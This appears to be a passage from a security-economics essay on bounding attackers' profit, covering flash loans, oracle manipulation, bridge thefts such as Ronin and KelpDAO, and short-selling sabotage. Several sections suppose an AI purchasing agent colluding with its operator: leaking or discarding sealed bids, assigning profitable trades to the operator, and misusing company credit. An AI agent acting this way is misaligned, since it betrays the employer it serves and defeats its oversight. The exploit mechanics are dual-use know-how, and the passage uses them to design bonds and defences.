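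### Positions held by AI agents

Mancino and Sevim's definitions apply to any system in which one party controls the order of actions, including a conventional exchange with no blockchain. An AI agent that routes orders, ranks bids or reads confidential requests can hold a similar position.

Suppose the purchasing agent collects sealed bids for laptops, and the company will pay at most $50,000. A supplier secretly working with the operator planned to bid $40,000, and two honest suppliers bid $46,000 and $49,000. If the agent can only reveal the other bids, its partner can raise its own bid to $45,900 and still win, a gain of $5,900. If the agent can also discard one bid, it discards the $46,000 one so that its partner can win at $48,900, a gain of $8,900. If it can discard both, the gain is $10,000.

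The company can do this calculation because it knows the agent's powers and the state they act on, and because the gains are in dollars. The bound must be larger if the agent can revise its decisions later, for the same reason that it must be larger for a validator that can rewrite blocks. For example, an agent that trades for both its employer and its operator, and assigns the trades to accounts at the end of the day, can give the profitable ones to the operator.

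Other features of blockchain trading don't carry over to agents that deal with people. Qin and colleagues point out that a blockchain trader can calculate a transaction's result in advance from a given state, and can combine several steps so that if one fails, all are cancelled. An agent dealing with people can do neither. A supplier may back out or report the scheme, so the agent might earn less than the formula suggests. An agent that can send emails or negotiate freely also has too many possible actions to list.

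Most of what an agent could sell has no public price, which is the largest difference from the blockchain setting. Babel and colleagues can add up gains because every balance is a number of tokens, and exchanges on the same blockchain quote prices for many of them. If the agent's orders reveal that the company is preparing a new product, the value of that information depends on which competitor learns it and how they use it. The $50,000 limit caps the overcharge on the laptops, but the company can't use its records to bound what a competitor would pay to see its orders.

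## Flash loans and borrowed leverage

The sandwich attacker in the earlier example made about four times as much with $1 million to spend as with $100,000. On many blockchains, limiting attackers' own wealth doesn't help bound their profit, because anyone can borrow millions of dollars for the length of one transaction, without collateral or a credit check.

### How a flash loan works

A flash loan relies on the rule that if one step of a blockchain transaction fails, all its steps are cancelled. A smart contract lends the money in an early step, the borrower uses it, and the contract checks at the end that the money has come back. If it hasn't, the whole transaction fails, which cancels the loan, and the borrower loses only the network's processing fee.

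The first flash loan on the lending platform Aave, in January 2020, was for $33.10. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025) counts about 10 million flash loans in 2024, worth over $2 trillion. Many have legitimate uses. For example, *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a trader who borrowed about $2 million, exchanged it for another dollar-pegged token in one market, exchanged it back in a second, and kept $16,182.

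Since a borrower can't default, the lender has no reason to ask who the borrower is or what they own. Competition has also kept fees low. *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021) lists fees of 0.3% at one provider, 0.09% at Aave and practically nothing at two others. At 0.09%, borrowing $10 million costs $9,000, which the borrower can pay out of the proceeds.

As Mandin explains, an ordinary flash loan can't exceed the money in the lender's pool, so "unlimited", the word Bank Underground's *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023) uses for these loans, is only roughly true. But some issuers offer "flash mints", in which they create new tokens for the borrower and destroy them on repayment. If the issuer doesn't set a maximum, the only limit on a flash mint is the largest number the software can store, which has 78 digits.

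### The limits that remain

Suppose a lending contract holds $5 million and lends up to two-thirds of the value of any tokens a borrower pledges. It takes the token's price from the exchange in the sandwich example, which holds $1 million and 1 million tokens. Developers call a source of prices for smart contracts an oracle.

An attacker can buy tokens to drive up the price, pledge some of them at that price, and borrow against them. It then sells the rest back to the exchange and never repays the lender. If the attacker spends D million dollars, the exchange's formula raises the price from $1 to (1 + D)² dollars. If it pledges *c* million tokens, its profit in millions of dollars, ignoring fees, is

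loan − *c*/(1 − *c*),

where the loan is the smaller of 5 and ⅔ × *c* × (1 + D)². The term *c*/(1 − *c*) is what the attacker loses on the exchange because it doesn't sell back the pledged tokens. The table shows the best result for different amounts of capital.

| Attacker's capital | Inflated token price | Amount borrowed from the victim | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.21 | None | None |
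| $1 million | $4 | $1.03 million | $0.40 million |
| $3 million | $16 | $5 million | $4.12 million |
| $10 million | $121 | $5 million | $4.93 million |
| $100 million | $10,201 | $5 million | $4.999 million |

The attack isn't profitable with $100,000, because the lender would still offer less for each token than the attacker paid for it, but with $3 million the attacker takes most of what the lender has. Someone with no money can get the results in the bottom rows by using a flash loan.

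A deeper market makes the attack more expensive but doesn't lower the maximum profit. If the exchange's reserves were ten times larger, an attacker with $10 million would make only $2.69 million, but one with $100 million would still make $4.94 million. Market depth protects the lender only if it is large compared with what attackers can borrow. A designer who can't guarantee that should assume attackers have unlimited capital and use the amount the lender can pay out, here $5 million, as the upper bound.

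### Two thefts in February 2020

Qin and colleagues reconstructed two early flash loan attacks, both of which cost lenders on the bZx platform money. In the 18 February attack, the attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and spent 900 ETH on sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, at two exchanges that bZx used as its price oracle. This made sUSD look about two and a half times as valuable as it was. The attacker then bought much more sUSD from a third seller, whose price had not moved, and pledged all of the sUSD to bZx as collateral.

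The pledged tokens were worth about 4,100 ETH at the true price, but bZx lent 6,799 ETH against them. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had 2,381 ETH left, or about $635,000. The transaction fee was about $119. The lenders lost about 2,700 ETH, 319 more than the attacker gained, because the attacker overpaid for sUSD while pushing up its price.

The attack of 15 February combined a flash loan with a second kind of leverage. The attacker borrowed 10,000 ETH and used 1,300 ETH as the deposit on a bet that bZx financed at five times the deposit. To place the bet, bZx bought a bitcoin-backed token at three times its market price. The attacker, who had borrowed some of the same token elsewhere, then sold it into the inflated market. Including the profit from unwinding the position over the next two days, the attacker made about $350,000. bZx's software contained a check that would have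 stopped the trade, but did not run it properly.

Neither attacker took as much as it could have. Qin and colleagues kept the steps of each attack in their original order and used a program to find the amounts that would earn the most. The attacker still had to repay the flash loan, and could not spend more than it had or borrow more than a pool held. Finding the best amounts took less than 13 milliseconds on average. These amounts would have raised the profit of the first attack to about $829,500 and that of the second to $1.1 million.

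The second attack could have earned more than the $1.1 million if blocks had held more computation in February 2020. The researchers replayed a larger version on a private copy of the blockchain and made 6,262 ETH, about $1.7 million at the exchange rate implied by their figure for the original theft. The $1.1 million corresponds to the 4,167 ETH made by a smaller version that would have fit in a block.

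A designer who took the largest past theft as the maximum profit would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of about two, even for the same flaw on the same day. Doubling or tripling past thefts would not have been safe either, since the program considered only one sequence of steps per attack. By Cao and colleagues' figures, a flash loan attack on another project, Harvest, took $26.6 million in October 2020, about 42 times the proceeds of the second bZx attack. Basing the estimate on the victim's money would have worked better. bZx had about 11,000 ETH available to lend, so the upper bound was roughly $3 million.

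Later thefts varied even more in size. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger of 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024. The attacks cost DeFi platforms between $80,000 and $197 million each, and $1.211 billion in total. Attacks that cost $10 million or more accounted for over 88% of the losses.

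### Borrowed votes

Many DeFi projects let token owners vote on what to do with the project's money. Suppose a project holds $10 million, and a majority of the votes costs $3 million to buy. Someone who buys the votes and steals the money is left with tokens that the theft has probably made worthless. Someone who borrows the tokens in a flash loan returns them before the price can fall, and pays only the loan fee. If the fee is 0.09%, the flash loan reduces the cost of corruption from as much as $3 million to $2,700, while the prize stays at $10 million.

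In April 2022, an attacker used borrowed votes in this way against Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-pegged token. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (Li, Bu et al., 2022) puts the loss at $182 million. This is evidently the single $181 million governance attack that Chowdhary mentions, which would make it about 15% of all the losses in Hall and Stieger's study. Both dollar figures are Beanstalk's losses, not the attacker's gain.

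### Loans against inflated collateral

Attackers can also exploit a lender without a flash loan if they have enough money to move a price and keep it there for a while. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of MNGO, the token of the lending platform Mango Markets. He used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow about $110 million from the platform's users. According to prosecutors, he did not intend to repay it.

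A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a federal judge overturned all three convictions in 2025. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains why the judge acquitted him of one charge, wire fraud. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. The judge also reasoned that Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral, because the software measured it. Prosecutors appealed that December, pointing out that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid.

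The ruling concerned criminal fraud, but it also matters for bonds because an operator forfeits a bond only for breaking a rule, and Eisenberg maintained that his trading strategy was legal. To deter such a scheme, the terms of an AI agent's bond must prohibit borrowing against a price the agent has manipulated.

Manipulating a price can cost far less than it did in the table. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes a September 2026 theft from Nostra, a lending platform on the Starknet blockchain. Nostra accepted its own token, NSTR, as collateral, although all the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000. The attacker set up a new market for NSTR with very little money in it, so a small purchase raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. That quote appears to have reached Nostra's oracle through a public price-tracking site. The oracle blended it with an accurate quote,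 and the resulting price was roughly 8,300 times too high.

One account then borrowed about $3.5 million against collateral worth $421, according to one independent reconstruction. The loan was more than six times the value of all the NSTR in circulation, so the size of the NSTR market would have been far too low as an upper bound. The attacker didn't need a flash loan because it never had to move the price in the main market.

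### What the defenses do to the bound

Most defenses against flash loans make the attack last longer than one transaction, so the attacker has to use its own money or find ordinary credit. The attacker also becomes exposed to price changes, which *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) notes are avoided when the loan is repaid within the same transaction. This extra risk may be small. When Qin and colleagues simulated ordinary arbitrage with 5,000 other transactions between the purchase and the sale, the delay reduced the average profit by $123 in one market, with a margin of error of $1,375, and by less than $2 in another. Delay should reduce profits more for an attacker that has distorted a price, because other traders can profit by pushing the price back.

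A lender can exploit this by using an average price over a period such as the last 30 minutes. A price that jumps and falls back within one transaction lasts for no time, so it doesn't affect the average. On a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds, 30 minutes is 150 blocks. To double the average by distorting the price for one block, the attacker has to raise it 151-fold. On the exchange in the example, that takes about $11.3 million, and the attacker loses some $10.4 million of it if other traders sell into the inflated market before the attacker can. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites earlier work by Angeris and Chitra, which found that the protection depends on the depth of the market and the cost of moving the price.

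If the lender could be sure that the average never exceeded *m* times the true price, the upper bound would fall. An attacker who borrows $5 million at a two-thirds lending limit has to leave behind tokens that appear to be worth $7.5 million and are really worth at least $7.5 million/*m*. Its profit is therefore at most

$5 million − $7.5 million/*m*.

For *m* = 2 that is $1.25 million. But to guarantee any value of *m*, the lender needs to know how much capital an attacker could raise for longer than one transaction. It also has to consider who controls the blocks, because a validator that produces two in a row can buy at the end of the first and sell at the start of the second, before anyone else can trade. The validator still needs the $11.3 million but loses almost none of it.

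Borrowers can also exploit slow price updates. Li and colleagues describe how the lending platform MakerDAO takes the median of several prices and waits an hour before using it, so that people can react to errors. If a $1 token loses 40% of its value during that hour, a borrower can buy it for 60 cents and borrow almost 67 cents against it.

The equivalent defense for voting is to count only tokens that people already held some time earlier, which makes votes from a flash loan useless. A waiting period between a proposal and the vote doesn't block flash loans if votes are counted only at the end, because the attacker can borrow tokens at the last moment. Even if only earlier holdings count, an attacker can regain much of the advantage with an ordinary loan. Borrowing $3 million of voting tokens for a week at 10% a year costs about $5,800. Qin and colleagues put the collateral for a typical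 DeFi loan at 125% to 150% of its value, so the borrower needs around $4 million. But the borrower owes tokens rather than dollars, so it can buy them back cheaply if the theft makes their price collapse.

A debt ceiling caps the total a protocol will lend against a token, which also caps the amount an attacker can take by falsifying the token's price. If Nostra had lent no more than $50,000 against NSTR in total, a false NSTR price could not have cost it more than $50,000, whatever the attacker's capital or skill. The designer gets this upper bound without any assumptions about the market. A limit on the size of flash loans is much weaker, because borrowers can combine loans from several lenders. In two of the nine attacks of 2020 that Cao and colleagues list, the attacker borrowed from two providers.

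Protecting prices also doesn't fix other flaws. In Hall and Stieger's study, as Chowdhary reports it, errors in contract logic accounted for 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% afterward. Such an error might let someone withdraw the same deposit twice, and limits on lending against a particular token would not stop that. The upper bound on the profit is then everything the flawed contract holds.

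### Credit open to an AI agent

Flash loan contracts don't check whether the borrower is a person. An AI agent that can send any transaction from a cryptocurrency wallet can take out a loan, even if the wallet contains only enough for the fee. Giving such an agent a small budget limits what it can lose or steal from its deployer, but not what it can take from others. If it can find a flawed contract, the designer can't infer its maximum profit from a $10,000 bond and a $50 wallet balance.

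Collateralized loans in DeFi are also open to anyone, but the collateral requirement limits how much they can multiply an agent's money. An agent can pledge tokens, borrow against them, buy more tokens and pledge those too. If each loan requires 150% collateral, $50,000 can support a position of at most $150,000. At 125%, the limit is $250,000.

The purchasing agent from the earlier examples, which has a bank account and no cryptocurrency, can't take a flash loan. It may still be able to borrow in the company's name, through an overdraft, a credit card or suppliers that let customers pay later. This credit is in one way more dangerous than a flash loan, because a thief can keep goods bought on credit. A flash loan has to be repaid, so it produces a profit only if there is something else to exploit.

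Suppose 20 suppliers each let the company order up to $20,000 of goods and pay after 30 days. The agent can then misuse $450,000, although its account holds only $50,000. If the operator resells the goods at 60% of their price, as with the laptops, it makes $290,000 including the cash. The company can calculate the $450,000 by adding its credit limits to the account balance, but it has to repeat the calculation whenever a supplier raises a limit or the agent opens a new account.

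## Bridges that held far more than it cost to corrupt their validators

Bridges between blockchains can hold hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few signatures may be enough to release all of it. An attacker who obtains those signatures can take the money without a loan or a clever sequence of trades.

### How a bridge pays out

Suppose somebody wants to use 10 ETH on another blockchain. They send the coins to a smart contract on Ethereum that locks them. The bridge's validators confirm the deposit and sign a message, and a contract on the other blockchain creates 10 tokens that represent the locked coins. To get the ETH back, the owner destroys the tokens, the validators sign another message, and the Ethereum contract releases the coins.

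The Ethereum contract checks only that enough validators signed. It can't check that anybody destroyed the tokens, because it can't read the other blockchain. Anyone who can produce enough validator signatures can withdraw the contract's whole balance, so that balance is the upper bound on profit.

The ratio that matters is

V / C,

where V is the most that one set of signatures can release and C is the cost of the cheapest way to obtain them. Corruption pays when the ratio is above 1. Suppose a bridge holds $600 million and requires signatures from five of its nine validators, each of whom has bonded $1 million. Bribing five of them costs about $5 million, so the ratio is 120.

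To make bribery unprofitable through bonds alone, each validator must post more than V/*m*, where *m* is the number of signatures required. With *n* validators, the total is more than V × *n*/*m*. Since *n* is at least *m*, the validators together must lock up more money than the bridge holds. In the example, they would need $120 million each, or $1.08 billion in all. If capital costs 10% a year, the bridge's users would have to pay $108 million a year in fees to cover it.

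### Ronin, March 2022

The company Sky Mavis set up the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin's bridge required signatures from five of nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), attackers obtained five validators' keys and withdrew 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar-pegged token, on 23 March 2022. Fortune (2022) put the total at about $622 million.

The five signatures were less independent than they looked. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so breaking into one company gave the attackers four keys. Axie DAO, an organization linked to the game, ran another. In November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf during a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it to get the fifth signature.

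Ronin's validators had no stake to lose because Sky Mavis had handpicked them under proof of authority, which relies on validators' identities rather than their deposits. A year later, cryptonewz (2023) reported that Ronin was switching to staking. If bonds had been the only protection against bribery in 2022, each validator would have needed to post more than $124 million.

Ronin had set the threshold at five because some validators' computers had trouble keeping up with the blockchain. A low threshold keeps a bridge running when machines fail, but an attacker then needs fewer signatures. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight. This would have cut the total bond needed to protect $622 million from $1.12 billion to $700 million, but it also meant that two offline validators could halt withdrawals, instead of five.

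Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ETH. Ronin's *Back to Building* attributes the delay to the lack of a proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis promised to repay users from its own funds and a $150 million funding round. It therefore lost money much as if it had posted a bond, but the threat of that loss could not deter outsiders because they bore none of it.

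### KelpDAO, April 2026

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ETH. It moved rsETH between blockchains using LayerZero, a messaging system that lets each application choose which verifiers must confirm its messages. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran.

On 18 April 2026, that verifier confirmed a message falsely stating that somebody had locked 116,500 rsETH on a blockchain called Unichain. The contract on Ethereum then released that amount, worth about $292 million. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attackers got the verifier to sign the message by tampering with the servers that supplied its information about Unichain, without stealing its signing keys.

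Kelp halted its contracts 46 minutes after the theft, which blocked attempts to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) puts the stolen tokens at 18% of all rsETH in circulation. Selling that many would have depressed the price. The security firm OpenZeppelin reports that the attackers instead pledged 89,567 of the tokens on the lending platform Aave and borrowed $190 million in ETH. The loan was about 85% of the pledged tokens' value before the theft, so the attackers' real gain was much closer to the nominal $292 million than is often the case with stolen tokens.

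LayerZero's report reviews five layers of defense, and none of them is a bond. The attackers began about six weeks before the funds were released, by tricking a LayerZero Labs developer into installing malicious software. Nobody has published what the attack cost, but even if the attackers spent $5 million, the value released was 58 times that.

### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero and Kelp blamed each other for the setup. LayerZero said in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, that Kelp had chosen a single verifier despite advice to use several. It later added that Kelp had originally required two verifiers and then switched to one.

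Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* that Kelp published screenshots of messages in which an alleged LayerZero employee approved the setup. Kelp also pointed out that the break-in had happened on LayerZero's servers. Unchained reports that Kelp claimed the two teams had reviewed the configuration in eight meetings over about two and a half years without LayerZero calling it a serious risk.

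Public data supports Kelp's claim that its choice was common. About 47% of roughly 2,665 active LayerZero applications relied on one verifier, and Unchained estimates that $4.5 billion was at risk in them. LayerZero replied that its defaults required several verifiers on almost all routes, and that its single-verifier templates used a dummy verifier that rejected every message until developers replaced it. Banteg, an independent researcher, couldn't prove which setup Kelp had started with, but observed that LayerZero was now criticizing its own default.

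LayerZero's bug bounty program didn't cover an application's choice of verifiers. In a statement published by cryptonewz (2026), LayerZero said that if it did, an application could make itself the only verifier and then claim a reward for reporting the weakness. The exclusion prevented that abuse, but it also meant the program paid nothing for a warning about Kelp's bridge.

Both main accounts could be true, since Kelp may have switched from two verifiers to one with LayerZero's approval. On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) conceded that it had been a mistake to serve as the only verifier for high-value transactions. In its final report ten days later, LayerZero still maintained that Kelp had made the switch. Whoever was responsible, outsiders could have spotted the danger, because the single-verifier setting was publicly visible on the blockchain before the theft, as Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand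 (2026) note in *Lessons Not Learned*.

### Whether more validators would have helped

Requiring more signatures is the obvious remedy, and it works if an attacker has to corrupt each validator separately. Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, had taken this approach much further than Ronin or Kelp. It split the keys to its vaults among 150 validators, and White reports that 100 of them were needed to sign a transaction. The network also replaced the keys every three days.

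On 21 November 2026, an attacker nevertheless took about $12.6 million, almost everything in Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The attacker registered as a validator with the minimum stake of 20,500 FLIP, Chainflip's own token. The account never joined the group that signs transactions, but existing validators accepted connections from it, and a flaw in the networking software they used let the attacker copy their shares of the keys. The first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered.

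The stake gave the attacker a way to reach the other validators, and the threat of losing it did not deter the theft. The 20,500 FLIP stake would have matched the loss only if each token had been worth over $600. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the attacker still used the old key to take another 10.48 bitcoins about three hours after the network had switched to new keys.

| Bridge | Signatures required | Loss | Loss per required signature | What the attacker compromised |
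|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | $622 million | $124 million | One company's systems, which also had access to a fifth signature |
| KelpDAO | 1 of 1 | $292 million | $292 million | The verifier's source of information |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | $12.6 million | $126,000 | Software that the validators had in common |

Chainflip was less vulnerable to bribery than Ronin. A bond of just over $126,000 per validator would have been enough to make selling signatures unprofitable, about a thousandth of what Ronin needed. The difference is partly because Chainflip required more signatures and partly because its vaults held less money.

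A bridge's security against break-ins depends less on how many validators it has than on how much they have in common. Suppose each validator has an independent 10% chance of being broken into each year. The chance that at least five of nine are broken into is then about 0.09%, and the chance for 100 of 150 is practically zero. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw in software that all of them run. The risk rises to about 1% for both groups, and adding more validators can't reduce it below that.

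Shared weaknesses can be hard to see from outside. SEAL, a group that helps cryptocurrency projects respond to attacks, gives the example of a wallet that requires three of five signatures, where four of the signers use the same custodian. An attacker who breaks into that custodian has four signatures, one more than the wallet requires.

### The cheapest route

For a bridge, the cost of corruption is the cheapest of four routes:

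C = min(cost of bribery, cost of stealing keys, cost of deceiving the validators, cost of bypassing them).

The bridge in the earlier example holds $600 million and has nine validators with bonds of $1 million each. Bribing five validators costs $5 million. If breaking into a validator's systems costs $300,000 and one company runs four of the nine, an attacker can get five keys with two break-ins, at a cost of $600,000. If tampering with the validators' shared source of information costs $400,000, that is the lowest of the three costs, so C is $400,000 and the ratio of the bridge's holdings to C is 1,500. Doubling every bond would raise the cost of bribery to $10 million but would not change C.

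*Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025) applies the same logic to bribery. It finds the cheapest group of validators that could corrupt each service, then takes the service with the lowest such cost. A bridge that connects many blockchains has a similar problem even when it handles a single token. Kelp's rsETH was on more than 20 networks. Among 20 networks there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible one-way connections, and if they all draw on the same reserve, the whole reserve is only as safe as the weakest connection.

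Ahmadvand and colleagues' records show how often attackers avoid paying for validators' cooperation. The records cover 72 cases in which a bridge was attacked or found to have a flaw between June 2021 and July 2026, with total losses of $3.52 billion. In 11 cases, attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a withdrawal, and losses were $1.095 billion. In seven, they deceived the signers with a false event, and losses were $318 million. In another ten, somebody stole or misused a key that could change the bridge's software or move its funds directly, and losses were $176 million.

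Programming errors accounted for 43 cases and $1.93 billion, more than half of the losses. In the attack on a bridge called Wormhole, a flaw in the signature check let the attacker create tokens without valid signatures. The attacker did this without compromising any signer's key, so a bond on the signers, however large, would not have made the attack more expensive.

A designer can find some of these routes by inspection. Ahmadvand and colleagues identified 29 cases that resulted from how people had set up and run a bridge. Blockchain data from before the attack showed the weakness in 21 of them, while the other eight had weaknesses hidden in private systems. Any route the designer misses can make the bridge look safer than it is.

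AI agents that approve payments can have the same weakness. Suppose a company's account holds $50,000, and its purchasing agent can't pay a supplier until two of three AI checkers confirm delivery. Each checker's operator has bonded $50,000, so bribing two of them costs more than $100,000. But if all three checkers read the same delivery record, and an employee of the shipping firm will alter it for $2,000, the ratio of the account balance to the cost of corruption rises from less than 0.5 to 25, even though all three checkers follow their instructions correctly.

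### Thefts are not defections

None of the three cases shows validators choosing to cheat. Investigators attribute the Ronin and KelpDAO thefts to North Korean hackers, and Chainflip's attacker never became an active validator. One could therefore reasonably object that these cases reveal poor security and provide little evidence about whether a bonded party would defect.

The thefts give a lower bound on what a defector could have taken, because the contracts pay out on the signatures regardless of who obtained them. LayerZero Labs could have signed the same false message on purpose. A Sky Mavis insider with enough access could have used the same five signatures, and 100 dishonest Chainflip validators could have emptied the same vaults. The thefts don't show how likely defection is. Sky Mavis and LayerZero Labs are known companies with businesses to protect, so they had more to lose than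 a bond.

The cases also matter for deciding when a validator should lose its bond. If it keeps the bond whenever it can blame a hacker, a dishonest validator can stage a break-in and steal the bridge's funds itself. The signatures would look the same on the blockchain as those from a real hack, so it is safer for the validator to lose the bond for any false signature, whatever the cause.

That rule would make honest operators pay for other people's crimes, but also give them a reason to prevent those crimes. If LayerZero Labs had posted a $292 million bond, removing a 1% annual chance of losing it would have been worth $2.92 million a year. The forfeited money could also have compensated the victims.

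### When the prize grows and the bond does not

A bond that was large enough when a bridge opened can become too small as deposits grow, even if the rules stay the same. If the nine-validator bridge began with $4 million, the $5 million needed to bribe its validators exceeded what an attacker could steal. Each later deposit made bribery more attractive, and by the time the balance reached $600 million, the same bonds covered less than 1% of it. Depositors have little reason to hold back, because the slight risk each one adds falls mostly on other people's money.

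Growth can also make validators easier to corrupt. The forgotten permission that let attackers obtain Ronin's fifth signature dated from a period when Sky Mavis needed help with a flood of new users, and the same surge in popularity had filled the bridge with funds. LayerZero admitted in its May apology that it had not tracked how much value its verifier was protecting.

A fixed stake doesn't solve this. Ronin's new system required each validator to have a stake of at least 250,000 RON, the network's own token. That minimum doesn't rise when people deposit more in the bridge, and its dollar value falls with the price of RON.

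Deb and colleagues propose using their insurance market to tie the cost of corrupting validators to the amount a bridge holds. A bridge would have to buy enough cover at every moment for all the tokens in transit. If demand for cover exceeded the available stake, the price of insurance would rise and attract more stake. This protects a bridge against an attack on the blockchain that sends the tokens, because such an attack exposes only recent transfers. If a set of signatures can empty the bridge's reserve, however, the cover has to match the whole reserve.

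The purchasing agent's contract should similarly require the operator to post a larger bond before the company adds money to the account.

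## Profiting from the collapse of the system one has a stake in

Raising the bond as the account grows protects against an attacker who wants the money in the account. Other attackers don't need to take anything, because they have placed a bet elsewhere that pays out if the system fails. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, named this the Goldfinger attack, after the villain of the 1964 James Bond film *Goldfinger*, who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold becomes more valuable.

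A saboteur who bets on a system's collapse can make more than a thief could steal from it, because the winnings come from people who took the other side of the bet and aren't limited by what the system holds. Kroll and colleagues say that governments and protest movements might also attack Bitcoin for reasons other than money. A saboteur who wants money would usually take a short position, which means borrowing tokens, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price to repay the loan. Someone who shorts $30 million of a token that then falls by 60% buys the tokens back for $12 million and keeps $18 million. Traders can make the same bet with derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else.

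### When the bet outweighs the bond

Let S be the size of the short position, *d* the fraction by which the price falls, G any direct gain such as stolen funds, *h* the cost of holding the position, and L the loss on the bond. The attack is profitable if

S × *d* + G − *h* > L.

Suppose a validator has posted a $10 million bond in the blockchain's own token and has shorted $30 million of that token. It attacks the blockchain without stealing anything, and the token's price falls by 60%. The short earns $18 million. Even if the blockchain slashes the entire bond, the validator is $8 million ahead before the cost of holding the short. At 10% a year, holding it for a month costs $250,000. *LASB* (Wang, Wu and Neumueller, 2026) reports an annual rate of about 89% during the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022. At that rate, a month would cost $2.2 million, and the attack would still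 be profitable.

If nobody slashes the bond, the validator loses only what the bond loses in value. For a bond of size A, that is *d* × A, so the profit from the short and the bond together is

*d* × (S − A).

| Short position | Gain from the short | Net result if the bond only falls in price | Net result if the blockchain slashes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$6 million | −$10 million |
| $10 million | $6 million | $0 | −$4 million |
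| $16.7 million | $10 million | $4 million | $0 |
| $30 million | $18 million | $12 million | $8 million |

A short position equal to the stake cancels the loss from a falling token, however far it falls. Slashing raises the break-even short from $10 million to $16.7 million, which is A/*d*. Slashing makes less difference the further the token falls, and if the token became worthless, a $10 million short would cover the loss of a slashed $10 million bond.

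### Bonds that only lose value

Deb and colleagues argue that token toxicity can fail completely against bribery, even if a successful attack makes the token worthless. They use the term for the damage an attack would do to validators' staked tokens, which some people expect to make validators behave.

Suppose 300 validators have each staked $1 million and earn $50,000 for honest work, and any 100 of them can break the ledger. A briber offers each validator $60,000 for joining an attack that fails and $1 for joining one that succeeds. The table shows what a validator ends up with.

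| Validator's choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, no slashing | $1,050,000 | $0 |
| Accepts, no slashing | $1,060,000 | $1 |
| Refuses, with slashing | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Accepts, with slashing | $60,000 | $1 |

Without slashing, a validator earns more by accepting the bribe, whether the attack succeeds or fails. If everyone expects the attack to succeed, 100 validators join and the briber pays $100 in total. The briber must show that it could pay almost $6 million if the attack failed, but it expects to keep that money, as in the P + epsilon attack. The bribe works because the collapse hurts every validator equally, while only those who join get paid.

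The table leaves out the case where one validator's choice decides the outcome. If exactly 99 others have accepted, joining turns $1,050,000 into $1. A validator that puts the chance of this at one in a thousand would want about $1,000 more to join. The attack would then cost around $100,000, still far less than the $300 million of stake it destroys. Token toxicity is a better deterrent when there are a few large validators, because each is more likely to be decisive.

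With slashing, the briber has to cover the $1 million stake that each of the 100 validators would lose, or over $100 million in total.

That figure assumes the token keeps its price. If the price falls by 60%, an honest validator's stake is then worth only $400,000. A validator who is sure the attack will succeed would accept slightly more than that, so the total falls to about $40 million. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* gives a similar caveat for Ethereum, where the penalty reaches its full size only if people don't expect the attack to lower the price. Slashing is therefore weakest against an attacker who is trying to cause a crash.

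### Collapse as a deterrent and a prize

A collapse is expensive for attackers who own a lot of the system's tokens or specialized equipment. Budish shows that mining machines can lose value faster than the currency they mine. If the machines account for 40% of the cost of mining, a lasting 20% fall in the currency's price halves the machines' value, and a 40% fall makes them worthless.

But this deters attackers only if an attack could destroy the currency, and in that case saboteurs can profit by betting on its destruction. Budish uses open interest, the total value of outstanding contracts, to indicate roughly how much they might make. In April 2024, open interest in Bitcoin futures was about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges and $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In June 2018, Budish had found only about $160 million.

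Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018), in *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism*, argue that staking protects better against sabotage than mining with general-purpose machines, which an attacker can reuse afterwards. That advantage shrinks if the attacker has shorted the token. Budish and colleagues want attacks to be expensive "for the right reasons", meaning that the guilty lose their stakes without the currency collapsing. But their measure of cost leaves out gains from short positions, so an attack can be expensive by that measure and still make money.

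Kroll and colleagues use a simple game to show how hard it is to defend against a bet of unknown size. A currency is worth V to its holders, who decide how much to pay miners, and a saboteur must outspend the miners to destroy it. If the holders know what the saboteur would gain, and it is less than V, they pay miners that amount and the currency survives. If they know only that the gain is between zero and V, with every amount equally likely, their best choice is to pay V/2 and accept a 50% chance of losing the currency. They would have to pay the full V to guarantee its survival.

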